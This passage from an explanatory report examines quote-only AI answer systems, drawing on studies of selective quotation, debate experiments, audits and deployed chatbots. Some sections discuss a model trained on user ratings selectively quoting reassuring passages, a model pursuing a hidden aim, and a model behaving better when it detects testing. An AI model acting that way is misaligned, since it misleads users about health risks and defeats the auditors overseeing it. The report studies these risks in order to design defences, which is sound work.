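Zhang, Wan and Bansal therefore built their own checker, ExtEval, which reached a correlation of 0.54. It compares what words like "they" refer to in the document and in the extract, looks for linking words whose neighbouring sentence is missing, and compares the emotional tone of the two texts. It was usually right when it reported a wrong reference (28 of 32 cases), but it found only 28 of the 60 that people had marked. The comparison of tone had a correlation of only 0.14 with people's judgements of the "other misleading information" type, which includes S1 alone.

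A current language model could look for exceptions directly. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' test of whether models can tell if a passage applies. The models accepted all the correct passages, so a checker like this would raise few false alarms, but it would miss more than a third of the passages about another case. If 5% of a system's answers contained such a passage, about 2% still would after the check. The models also correctly accepted 96% of the false passages, because those passages concerned the right case and the models were checking whether they applied, not whether they were true.

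### Why rewriting a passage gives up exactness

A model could also repair S2 by replacing "do so" with what it refers to, but the leaflet leaves that open, so the model would have to decide. "Must not take these tablets" forbids them altogether until she has asked a doctor. "Must not take one tablet every six hours" is closer to S1, but it could suggest that one every twelve hours is fine.

Models and programs can misjudge what a word like "they" or "that" refers to. Zhang, Wan and Bansal wrote a simple program to replace each misleading "they" or "that" with the words it stood for in the article, and it corrected 16 of the 28 wrong references they gave it. Today's models would probably do better, but the renderer could no longer guarantee the result, because the corpus would contain no identical text to check it against. Square brackets around the new words would at least show the reader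 where the quotation stops, but the answer would then mix quoted words with added ones.

Deciding how much context to restore is also hard. "These tablets" could be replaced with the medicine's name, with its name and strength, or with both plus the edition of the leaflet. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* describes judgments about whether a claim has "sufficient" context as subjective and favors including as much as possible, but each addition takes the text further from the original.

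People can rewrite passages in advance and approve the new wording for the renderer to copy exactly. The text is then no longer the leaflet's, so the label should read "Adapted from the leaflet". Worledge and colleagues point out that a careful reader only has to check that an exact quotation hasn't been taken out of context, but with a paraphrase she also has to compare the wording with the source. Their annotators took over 40% longer to check paraphrased sentences against the sources than quoted ones.

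## Can a model steer readers by choosing which true passages to show?

Selective quotation means showing exact passages that favour one conclusion while leaving out those that count against it. A selector that omits context by accident may alarm one reader and reassure the next, but a biased selector pushes all its readers in the same direction. The renderer still displays every answer because each quotation is genuine. A system can quote selectively without anyone intending it, since the term describes only what is displayed.

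### Where a lean could come from

Many developers train models on users' ratings. Someone who asks whether a medicine is safe may prefer a reassuring answer, and she can't give it a lower rating for omitting a warning she has never seen. With the leaflet, such training could reward the model for quoting S3, "Most users report no side effects", and penalise it for quoting S4, which warns of the severe rash.

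Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a related effect with written arguments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They assigned a language model either the right or the wrong answer to defend, and had it advise a judge, also a language model, that could not see the source text. When they generated up to 16 arguments at a time and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive, the adviser improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. The researchers chose among finished arguments and did not train the adviser, so the result shows which answers selecting for approval favours, but not how far training would push a model towards them.

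The operator may also want answers that favour one side. A manufacturer that runs the leaflet system could tell the selector to prefer reassuring passages. It could also keep unfavourable documents out of the approved corpus, and then even an unbiased selector would give a one-sided answer. Companies present evidence selectively without language models too. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that mutual fund companies advertise their better-performing funds.

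A model might also acquire an aim of its own in training, such as keeping users in the conversation, and choose passages that serve it. Its private reasoning might not reveal this. This possibility is speculative, and the experiments described here did not test for it, because the researchers told the models which answer to support. Khan and colleagues' models at first often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so the researchers reworded the prompts to make this rarer.

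### Ten trial reports

An invented example shows how far a selector can steer readers with true passages. A corpus holds reports of ten trials of a drug. Each trial has a 70% chance of a positive result if the drug works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The system may show three reports, and the selector picks positive ones whenever it can.

A reader who sees three positive reports should update the odds that the drug works (the probability that it works divided by the probability that it fails) as follows:

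new odds = old odds × (chance of this display if the drug works ÷ chance of it if the drug fails)

The result depends on how she thinks the system picked the reports. If it picked three at random, the probability that all three would be positive for a failed drug is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. If it selected only positive reports, it could show three whenever at least three of the ten were positive, which happens 62% of the time for a failed drug.

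| How the reader thinks the system chose | Chance if the drug works | Chance if it fails | Odds multiplied by | Her belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 34.3% | 2.7% | 12.7 | 93% |
| To show positives | 99.8% | 61.7% | 1.6 | 62% |

Suppose the corpus contains three positive reports and seven negative ones, the most likely mix if the drug doesn't work. Someone who read all ten would divide the odds by 30 and put the chance that the drug works at 3%. A trusting reader shown only the three positive quotations would put it at 93%.

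A larger corpus gives the selector more to choose from. With fifty reports, a failed drug would have at least three positive reports over 99.99% of the time, so a well-informed reader would learn almost nothing from three positive quotations.

### When silence gives the selector away

Economists have studied this problem as the disclosure of verifiable information, where a seller can hide evidence but can't forge it. In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom showed that a sceptical buyer may not need to see the hidden evidence.

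Suppose sellers have medicines with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller can either prove their score or stay silent. If buyers assume that a silent seller's medicine is average, at 50, every seller with a higher score will reveal it. The medicines of the sellers who stay silent then average 25, so sellers with scores above 25 will reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats until only a seller with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by revealing it, so buyers can assume that a silent seller's medicine scored 0.

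The trial example shows this on a small scale. If the selector has room for three positive reports but shows only two, a reader who knows how it chooses will conclude that there were only two, and should then divide the odds by 161.

Unravelling needs several assumptions, and a quote-only system guarantees just one of them:

| Assumption | In a quote-only system |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge the evidence. | True, since the renderer copies every passage from the corpus. |
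| The reader knows what evidence the selector has. | Usually false, since she has not read the corpus. |
| The selector could show all of it. | False if the system shows at most three passages. |
| The reader knows which conclusion the selector favours. | Usually false, since even the developer may not know. |
| The reader treats silence as bad news. | Often false in experiments. |

Dye (1985) examined what happens when readers don't know whether the evidence exists. Suppose that only half the medicines have been through a trial. A buyer who sees no score cannot tell an untested medicine from a bad one, so a seller can withhold any score lower than the one buyers would assume if they saw none. The cutoff is about 41, because untested medicines average 50, those with withheld scores average about 21, and the two groups together average about 41. If 90% of medicines had been through a trial,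 buyers would be more suspicious of a missing score, and only sellers with scores below 24 would withhold them.

A selector can also hide a relevant warning by abstaining with a reply such as "The leaflet does not answer this." That reply is often true, and the more often it is, the less reason a user has to doubt it when it is false.

### Readers are not sceptical enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a simple laboratory game. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A patient who consults a leaflet system rarely gets feedback on what it left out.

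Partial disclosure does not seem to make people more suspicious either. In the *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* experiment, senders could reveal either one attribute or two. With two, they revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a sender who revealed only one, but the receivers did not become more suspicious. A user who reads a genuine passage about side effects may likewise not wonder why the system showed nothing about other medicines.

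Farina and colleagues studied selection directly, in a game close to the trial example. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew lettered balls from it. The letter A made up 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% in the yellow one, while D made up 10% in the red urn and 45% in the yellow one. A sender saw the urn and the balls, then showed some of the balls to a receiver, who estimated the chance that the urn was red. The sender earned more for a higher estimate, and the receiver earned more for an accurate one. In one version, the sender could show up to three balls out of ten. The 414 students who took part knew all these rules, and after each of the 30 rounds they learned which urn it had been and which balls the sender could have shown.

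Receivers did allow for selection. When the sender had only one ball, an A led them to put the chance of red at 82% on average. When the sender had picked the A from fifty balls, they put it at 64%. But they did not allow for selection fully:

| Balls the sender could show | Average overestimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 of 3 | 5.2 |
| Up to 3 of 10 | 5.3 |
| Up to 3 of 50 | 12.1 |

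The researchers measured the overestimate against the best possible guess given how the senders actually behaved. The figure for ten balls is only weak evidence of an error, since chance alone would produce one that large about 9% of the time. So the reader whose estimate rises to 93% after three positive reports is an extreme case, and people who know the rules do much better. But a user of a quote-only system knows far less than these students did, because she doesn't know how many passages exist or what the selector wants.

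Some senders passed up chances to mislead. When senders showed three of ten balls, 9% of them belonged to a group that showed the best balls if the urn was red but often showed the worst if it was yellow, although this cost them money. When they showed three of fifty, the share was 17%.

### Models that quote for an assigned answer

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019), models chose sentences from a text to support whichever answer the researchers assigned. The questions came from RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese students, and each had four possible answers. Readers saw only the question, the answers and one exact sentence from the text. The experiment therefore tests the selection step of a quote-only system almost by itself, although the models did no private reasoning.

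| What readers saw | Chose the assigned answer when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| A sentence chosen by people | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| A sentence chosen by the best model | 74.6% | 31.1% |

Showing readers one true sentence selected by a model roughly doubled the share who chose a given wrong answer. The model, small by today's standards, selected such sentences about as well as people did. It had learned to predict which sentences would sway another model, and this training didn't require the correct answers. A company that logs which quotations users find convincing could train a selector in a similar way.

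Perez and colleagues then had a separate selector choose sentences to support each answer, and showed readers all the chosen sentences together, about three per question. Readers answered up to 73.2% of questions correctly, compared with 82.3% when they had the whole text of about eighteen sentences. It is not clear that competition between the selectors produced this result, because readers scored 69.7% with sentences that a program picked only for their similarity to the question, and did worse than that with some of the competing selectors.

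### Opposing arguments with quotations

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added written arguments to the excerpts. They hired 14 writers to defend a right or a wrong answer to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each writer gave an argument of up to 500 characters and one to three excerpts from the story. Another 194 people then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers.

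All of them could look at the story during that time. With the story alone, they chose correctly in 63–70% of cases, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding quoted excerpts for both answers raised this to 72–74%, but adding the arguments as well lowered it slightly, to 68–72%. The number of excerpts also influenced readers, who chose an answer more often when more excerpts supported it.

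The researchers suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer replied to the other. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. People still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

Khan and colleagues got a much better result two years later, using the same collection of questions and GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. Two copies of the model each defended one answer over three rounds. They could reason in hidden text and support their arguments with quotations, and a program marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly. The debates were therefore mixed answers with two other parts of the quote-only design, private reasoning and an exact check. The judges could not see the story:

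| Help given to the judge | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, assigned the right answer half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

### Why the results differ

The difference probably comes mostly from whether readers could see the story. Parrish and colleagues' readers could skim it themselves, so an argument had to add to what they found. Khan and colleagues' judges saw only what the debaters showed them, so any relevant quotation was new information. These judges were also trained, and the researchers had kept only 21 of 30. The time limit seems to matter less, since Parrish and colleagues got similar results in pilot tests with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

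When Khan and colleagues let debaters only quote, GPT-4-Turbo judged much more accurately than when the debaters could also argue. The same was true with a single adviser. Parrish and colleagues' readers also did best with excerpts and no arguments. A model that can only select quotations therefore seems less able to mislead than one that can write its own words, which is a point in favour of quote-only systems.

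That advantage may depend on the kind of question. Khan and colleagues used only questions with one clear answer in the story, so the debater on the wrong side had little to quote. The corpus of trial reports contains good quotations for both sides, and none of these experiments tested questions where both sides had good quotations. The experiments also used older models, and a newer one should be better at finding persuasive passages for either side.

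Khan and colleagues analysed the mistakes human judges made with a single adviser. In 74% of them, the judge could not get the adviser to reveal the key passage. The judges asked for contrary evidence, but when the adviser gave none, they couldn't tell whether none existed or the adviser was withholding it.

### A second selector for the other side

The obvious response is to run a second selector that searches for passages that count against the first one's conclusion. For the woman with kidney disease, if the first selector returns S1, the second could search for passages that limit S1 and return S2.

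With the trial reports, the second selector would show up to three negative results beside the three positive ones:

| Reports in the corpus | What the reader sees | What all ten reports imply |
|---|---|---|
| 7 positive, 3 negative | 3 positive, 3 negative | Multiply the odds by 30 |
| 5 positive, 5 negative | 3 positive, 3 negative | Leave the odds as they were |
| 3 positive, 7 negative | 3 positive, 3 negative | Divide the odds by 30 |
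| 2 positive, 8 negative | 2 positive, 3 negative | Divide the odds by 161 |

The reader no longer becomes 93% confident in a drug that fails, but the display looks balanced even when the evidence is not. Both selectors can fill their three places 62% of the time, whether the drug works or fails, and she then learns nothing about the drug from the display. This remedy works better for questions that a single passage can settle, such as whether an exception exists, than for questions that depend on how much evidence each side has.

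The second selector also has to choose passages well. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. If both selectors are copies of one model, they may share its bias, and the same side may always get the weaker case.

In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a court in which two opposed parties choose what evidence to disclose. They find that cross-examination meant to show that the other party withheld evidence makes the court's decisions worse unless there are suitable safeguards. A quote-only system could avoid such accusations by showing both sides' passages under fixed labels.

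### Counting the passages left out

The renderer could print "Showing 3 of 10 trial reports" above the quotations. A reader who sees this and suspects that the model chose reports favoring one side can multiply her odds by 1.6 instead of 12.7. But the receivers in Farina and colleagues' study always knew how many balls the sender had, and they still overestimated by 12 points when there were fifty. A reader given only the count must still work out how much to correct for the selection.

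A count of the reports by result, such as "3 positive, 7 negative", lets a reader divide the odds by 30 without reading any of them. People have to label the reports in advance, and an ordinary program has to count them, because a biased selector would also bias the count. Labelling is feasible for trials with a stated outcome but hard for a library of legal opinions. Even an accurate count can mislead if all three positive reports describe the same trial.

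The total also depends on which passages are counted. If the model choosing the quotations sets the total, it can leave the negative reports out of the count as well. If the retrieval program sets it, the reader may see "3 of 412 passages" when most of the 412 are irrelevant.

Showing more passages reduces the selector's freedom. If the system showed five of the ten reports, all positive, a sceptical reader could multiply the odds by 6.3. When Farina and colleagues let senders with ten balls show three instead of one, the correlation between the true urn and the receivers' guesses rose from 0.26 to 0.62. With fifty balls, it fell from 0.23 to 0.15, though the drop may be due to chance. Forcing the selector to use every available slot would achieve little, because senders with ten or fifty balls already used at least 95% of theirs.

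When the passages are all of one kind, such as trial reports, the renderer could instead pick three at random. The trusting reader's calculation would then be correct, and the reader would see three positive quotations for a failed drug only 2.7% of the time. Random choice makes no sense for a leaflet, because the woman needs S2 specifically.

### Letting readers search the corpus

A search box lets readers look for passages the selector left out. It should use an ordinary search program, since a search that runs through the selector would have the same bias. It also works only if the operator lets readers search the whole corpus, which may be confidential.

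The experiments suggest that few readers would benefit directly from access to the full documents. Parrish and colleagues' readers had the whole story and still did better when someone had picked out excerpts for both sides. Searching also requires some idea of what is missing. A user who has read only that most people report no side effects has no reason to search for "rash". Asking the model that chose the passages is no substitute for searching, as Khan and colleagues' judges found when they questioned a lone adviser.

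Open search is more useful to people who have time and a reason to look, such as pharmacists, journalists and competitors. If one of them reports that the system regularly omits a warning, every later user benefits.

### Audits with known answers

An auditor can detect a bias toward one conclusion more easily across many answers than in one. She collects questions for which experts have marked every relevant passage in the corpus and noted which conclusion it supports. She then runs the system on these questions and counts how many passages supporting each conclusion it leaves out.

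A selector that omits passages by mistake should omit them from both sides at similar rates. If the two sides have equally many relevant passages and the system omits 100 in total, about 50 should come from each. A split of 65 to 35 or worse would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Such a split would not prove bias, because negative results described in vague language may be harder to recognise. To separate the two explanations, the auditor can swap the names of two drugs throughout a test copy of the corpus. If the omissions then move with the names instead of staying with the same passages, the selector favours one of the products.

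The model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Auditors can make the test harder to detect by sampling questions that real users have already asked and having experts mark the relevant passages afterwards. This takes more work because the experts have to search the corpus anew for each question.

An audit of the selector can't detect documents that the operator never put in the corpus. To find those, the auditor needs to compare the corpus with an outside list, such as a public register of clinical trials. If the register lists seventeen trials of a drug and the corpus includes only ten of them, she can ask the operator why the other seven are missing.

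## What do users lose when the model may not write, and when is that acceptable?

Suppose a man took one of the tablets at 3 a.m. and asks at 7 a.m. whether he may take another. A model that may write could tell him "Not until 9 a.m." A quote-only system can show him S1, "Adults may take one tablet every six hours", but he has to work out the time himself.

A woman who reads only Polish loses more. The selector may match her question to S1 and S2, but the renderer will display them in English. If the model translated them, she would read text that nobody had approved. The manufacturer can add an official Polish leaflet to the corpus, but it would need one for every language its customers read.

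A quote-only system can't simplify a passage, apply a rule to someone's circumstances, or state a conclusion that follows from two documents together. If no document covers the question, it can only abstain.

Leaving the last step of an answer, such as a calculation, to the reader is sometimes safer. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, the answers were usually right. But on 4 August, Google's Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the year's total so far, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the total included arrivals on 1 August. A system that could only quote would have had to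 find the official half-year figure or show nothing.

### Five kinds of answer

Worledge and colleagues measured what users gain and lose as a model gets more freedom to write. They distinguish five kinds of answer:

| Kind | What the model may do |
|---|---|
| Extractive | Choose extracts from the sources |
| Quoted | Join exact quotations with a few words of its own |
| Paraphrased | Reword the sources without adding or removing information |
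| Entailed | Also shorten them and draw conclusions that follow from them |
| Abstractive | Also add claims that the sources do not contain |

A quote-only system gives extractive answers, and a quoted answer is a mixed answer with very little text from the model.

The researchers first surveyed 200 people, 50 from each of four generations. Those who had used both search engines and chatbots without citations preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, because they could see where the information came from. They preferred chatbots for lower-stakes research, because chatbots were convenient and gave personalised answers. The survey dates from 2024, and people may trust chatbots more now.

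Next, 31 paid raters judged answers to 480 questions. The questions were ordinary Google searches, similar searches that asked for an explanation suitable for a third-grader, questions that needed facts from several sources, and requests for medical advice. GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers from retrieved extracts, then rewrote them as the three freer kinds. The researchers also tested Gemini as it was in August and September 2024, and GPT-4 answering without sources, with citations added afterwards.

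| Answer | Average words | Sentences not fully supported by their citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 10% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 11% |
| Entailed | 33 | 15% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 24% |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 34 | 57% |
| Gemini | 48 | 83% |

Raters also took up to three times as long to check a sentence in the freest answers as in the quoted ones. Most of the unsupported sentences in quoted answers had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In entailed answers, the citation for an unsupported sentence usually supported only part of it, so the reader had to open the source to find the unsupported part.

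Worledge and colleagues report that raters scored GPT-4's answers without sources over 200% higher for usefulness than the extracts. Raters used a scale from 1 to 3, on which one average cannot be more than 200% higher than another, so the researchers presumably rescaled the ratings. Raters also judged only whether an answer seemed useful, and many would not have known if it was wrong.

The comparison probably underrates quote-only systems. The extracts were blocks of about 1,000 characters, much of it irrelevant, while a good selector would pick out the relevant sentences. Its answers would be more like the quoted answers, in which 82% of the words were quotations. The quoted answers received the top rating for usefulness in about 70% to 80% of the cases the researchers sampled, and those to medical questions did best.

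Quoted answers that did not get the top rating had different faults depending on the question. The table shows how often each fault occurred among these answers. An answer could have more than one fault.

| Question | Too long | No conclusion | Wrong style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | 38% | 10% | 3% |
| For a third-grader | 44% | 8% | 72% |
| Facts from several sources | 63% | 53% | 0% |
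| Medical advice | 80% | 8% | 0% |

One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The answer consisted of four quoted facts about the films and their directors, one Argentine and one British, without a direct "no". Another question was how often people with diabetes should check their blood sugar. The answer contained nine quotations, including instructions for pricking a finger.

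GPT-4 also answered fewer questions when it had to rely on sources. In a test of 300 questions where the system had to find its own sources, it left 44 unanswered when it had to use them and only 4 when it could answer from memory. Nearly three quarters of the 44 went unanswered because the search found nothing suitable. When the researchers supplied sources known to contain the answer, the system answered all 300 questions.

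### SafeLLM

Hospital staff can interpret a guideline better than most patients can interpret a leaflet, so they should lose less when a system only quotes. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of extracting answers from clinical guidelines. The paper presents extraction as an alternative to rewriting for organisational documents in general, including staff policies, but its experiments used only clinical guidelines. They also did not include a system that writes freely, so they can't show how extraction compares with rewriting.

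The questions came from three sets of guidelines:

| Guidelines | Questions | Average length in words | Who wrote the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| University College London Hospital | 96 | 746 | Clinicians |
| Somerset NHS Trust | 50 | 3,153 | Clinicians |
| NICE, the national body | 500 | 5,224 | GPT-4o-mini, with human review |

In every method, the model first chooses the one guideline that fits the question. LINES is a quote-only design in which the model points to text by line number. In COPY, the model must write out the relevant sentences exactly. In Safety, it must give the smallest safe set of sentences, each labelled as answering the question, adding a necessary detail or being critical for safety.

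With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, LINES recovered 94% of the words in the London hospital's reference answers, compared with 83% for COPY and 80% for Safety. But its answers were more than twice as long, and only 54% of their words were in the reference answer, compared with 79% for COPY. COPY therefore had a higher F1 score, which combines these two measures. Ive and colleagues prefer LINES because they consider a missing instruction worse than an unnecessary one.

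Three clinicians among the researchers then compared the answers to the 96 questions with the original guidelines:

| Rating | LINES | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Asking for a small, safe answer led to 16 major omissions. In a case of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the Safety answer left out the follow-up with a cardiologist and the medicine that protects the stomach during treatment. The LINES answers were longer, which probably explains much of the difference.

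The clinicians found no major omissions in 96 answers, which is a good result, though the true rate of major omissions could still be about 3%. The result is also hard to reconcile with their rating four of the LINES answers as irrelevant, since an irrelevant answer would seem to omit everything important. Only 12 of the questions were rated by all three clinicians, who fully agreed on completeness for six.

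LINES selected too much text from long documents. On the NICE guidelines, GPT-5-mini selected an average of 441 words per question, while the reference answers averaged 28. A doctor in a hurry might not find the relevant line. In a method called JuniorDoc, the model first drafted an answer from memory, as a junior doctor might, then looked for guideline sentences that supported or corrected it. With GPT-5-mini, this cut the length to 193 words and still recovered 92% of the reference words, compared with 94% for LINES. With the other two models tested on these guidelines, JuniorDoc was both shorter and more complete than LINES. The model in JuniorDoc copied out the sentences itself. A quote-only system could also use a draft as private reasoning, provided the model then returned line numbers.

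### Prewritten and generated replies in a mental health program

People can also write replies for a chatbot in advance, in a style that suits its users. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) compared a rules-based version of Woebot, a self-help program for mood and anxiety, with a version that used OpenAI models to write replies. They randomly assigned 79 adults to the rules-based version and 81 to the generative one for two weeks in late 2023.

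| Measure | Rules-based | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Bond with the program, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problem described correctly, according to the user | 69% | 98% |
| Average number of sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |

Neither version caused a serious adverse event. The generative version had several safeguards, including filters on what users typed and on what the model wrote. The research team read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. They flagged four replies as undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had typed in Spanish. The fourth told a user who felt hungover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

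The trial was too small and too short to establish that the two versions are equally safe or satisfying. Woebot Health paid for it and employed all the researchers, including those who reviewed the replies. The company also excluded people who had recently attempted suicide or had active plans to do so, and the models used are now several generations old.

The similar satisfaction scores suggest that users don't necessarily mind replies that no model generated. But Woebot's staff designed the rules-based program for conversation, while manufacturers write leaflets for all patients at once. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how people would react to leaflet sentences, or about factual questions, where the wording of a rule matters. The 69% points to a loss that users of a quote-only system would also face. Text written in advance often fails to reflect what a person has just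 said, and a quote-only system could not restate their problem at all.

### Letting the model write some of the answer

A mixed answer can supply the missing conclusion. For the man who took a tablet at 3 a.m., the model could write "Not until 9 a.m." and quote S1 underneath. Anthropic's Citations feature produces answers of this type. If the model miscalculates, he can check its sentence against the quoted rule, though he may read only the first line.

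*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system for aircraft maintenance, where engineers need exact procedures and limits from certified manuals. The model switches between writing freely and quoting under constrained decoding. The constraint ensures that a quoted limit matches the manual, but the model may still misstate when that limit applies, because it writes that explanation freely.

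### Checking a free answer with a second model

GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions about British government services, lets the model write the whole answer. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the system retrieves official guidance and instructs a Claude model to answer only from that guidance. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the system gives a partial answer.

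The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes one model call that checks the user's question for attempts to manipulate the system. Another checks the finished answer and returns the numbers of any rules it breaks, such as those against personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The document lists no check of whether the answer agrees with the guidance. According to the Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024), the team added the second check after testers exposed problems that it did not think better prompts could fix. The team also considered a separate call for each rule, which would be more transparent but slower and more expensive.

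The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the operator's own results from two pilots with more than 10,000 users. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, and the system answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Many of the inaccurate answers were incomplete rather than false. All 508 attempts to provoke a harmful or inappropriate answer failed. Of the app users surveyed, 73% found the system useful, but that figure seems to come from only 45 responses.

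The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which explains tax to the public, ran a small independent test in May 2026, reported in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot did well on a question about £5,000 of bank interest, explaining that savings income requires a tax return only above £10,000, but that other circumstances might require one anyway. However, it also told a user that giving a house to a sister would incur no capital gains tax, when it can. Someone with a pension of £33,000 asked about returning a heating payment, and the chatbot answered "No", which is right only if their total income is within the £35,000 limit. The answer then suggested checking the limit, but a hurried reader might not read that far.

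A filter for personal data and political rhetoric would pass both answers. A quote-only system would have shown the pensioner the rule about total income, and she is better placed than the model to tell whether she has any other income. It would have helped less with the house, because the rule treats a gift as a "disposal" at market value, and many people wouldn't realise that this applies to them.

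A second model could instead check each answer against the guidance. If 90 of 100 answers are right, and the checker rejects eight of the ten wrong ones and five of the right ones, users would see 87 answers, two of them wrong. That would be a large improvement, but a stricter checker would also reject more right answers, and the users who asked those questions would get nothing, as they do when a quote-only system abstains.

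### Which design suits which task?

Quote-only answers are best when the exact wording has official force and the reader can interpret it. An engineer looking up a limit in an aircraft manual needs the certified figure and knows how to use it. Worledge and colleagues recommend extracts or quotations for lawyers looking for case documents and for doctors reading patients' histories. They recommend paraphrased or entailed answers, checked by an expert, for simplifying a medical record, because the patient may not understand the original.

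Officials who decide asylum claims also need exact wording, since a single condition in a policy may decide a claim. The campaign group Open Rights Group reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the UK Home Office does not check the quality of the text its policy search tool generates. Caseworkers are trained to apply policy, so quoted passages would probably serve them well. A claimant reading the same passages without a lawyer might need an explanation.

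The harm of a wrong answer matters only in comparison with the harm of no answer. Suppose a system that writes freely gives a harmful answer to 3% of questions, while a quote-only system never does but leaves 15% of users without an answer they can use. If the two systems otherwise do equally well, the quote-only system causes less harm when a wrong answer is more than five times as harmful as none. That is probably true of a question about a dose, provided the user can phone a pharmacist, but probably not of one about library opening hours. The estimate must also include the harm that quote-only systems do cause, for example by showing S1 without S2.

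An assessment of what users lose should also include what they do when the system doesn't answer. If the leaflet system has nothing to quote about alcohol, many people will ask a general chatbot, which may answer from memory, the kind of answer the developer wanted to avoid. The developer can reduce gaps in the leaflets by recording the questions the system could not answer and asking the manufacturer to cover the common ones in the next leaflet.

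Worledge and colleagues suggest sending each question to the design that suits it, so that a health question gets a quotation and a request for party ideas gets a freely written answer. But a model would usually make that decision. If it mistakes a question about doses for small talk, or a user manipulates it, the renderer no longer protects the answer. A developer can avoid this by letting the user choose between two separate screens.

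Abstention is most dangerous in an emergency. If someone types "my skin is peeling and I can't breathe", the selector might not match this to the rash in S4, and a reply that the leaflet does not answer the question could delay help. Even S4 would be inadequate, because it says to stop the tablets but not to call an ambulance. The developer can have doctors write a fixed emergency message in advance, which the system shows whenever a separate program detects signs of danger. Similarly, in both versions of Woebot, a classifier screened everything users typed for signs that they might harm themselves or others. When it found any, the program offered a list of helplines and did not pass the message to the language model. The leaflet system should show its emergency message too often rather than too rarely, since an unnecessary warning usually takes up only a few seconds of a user's time.
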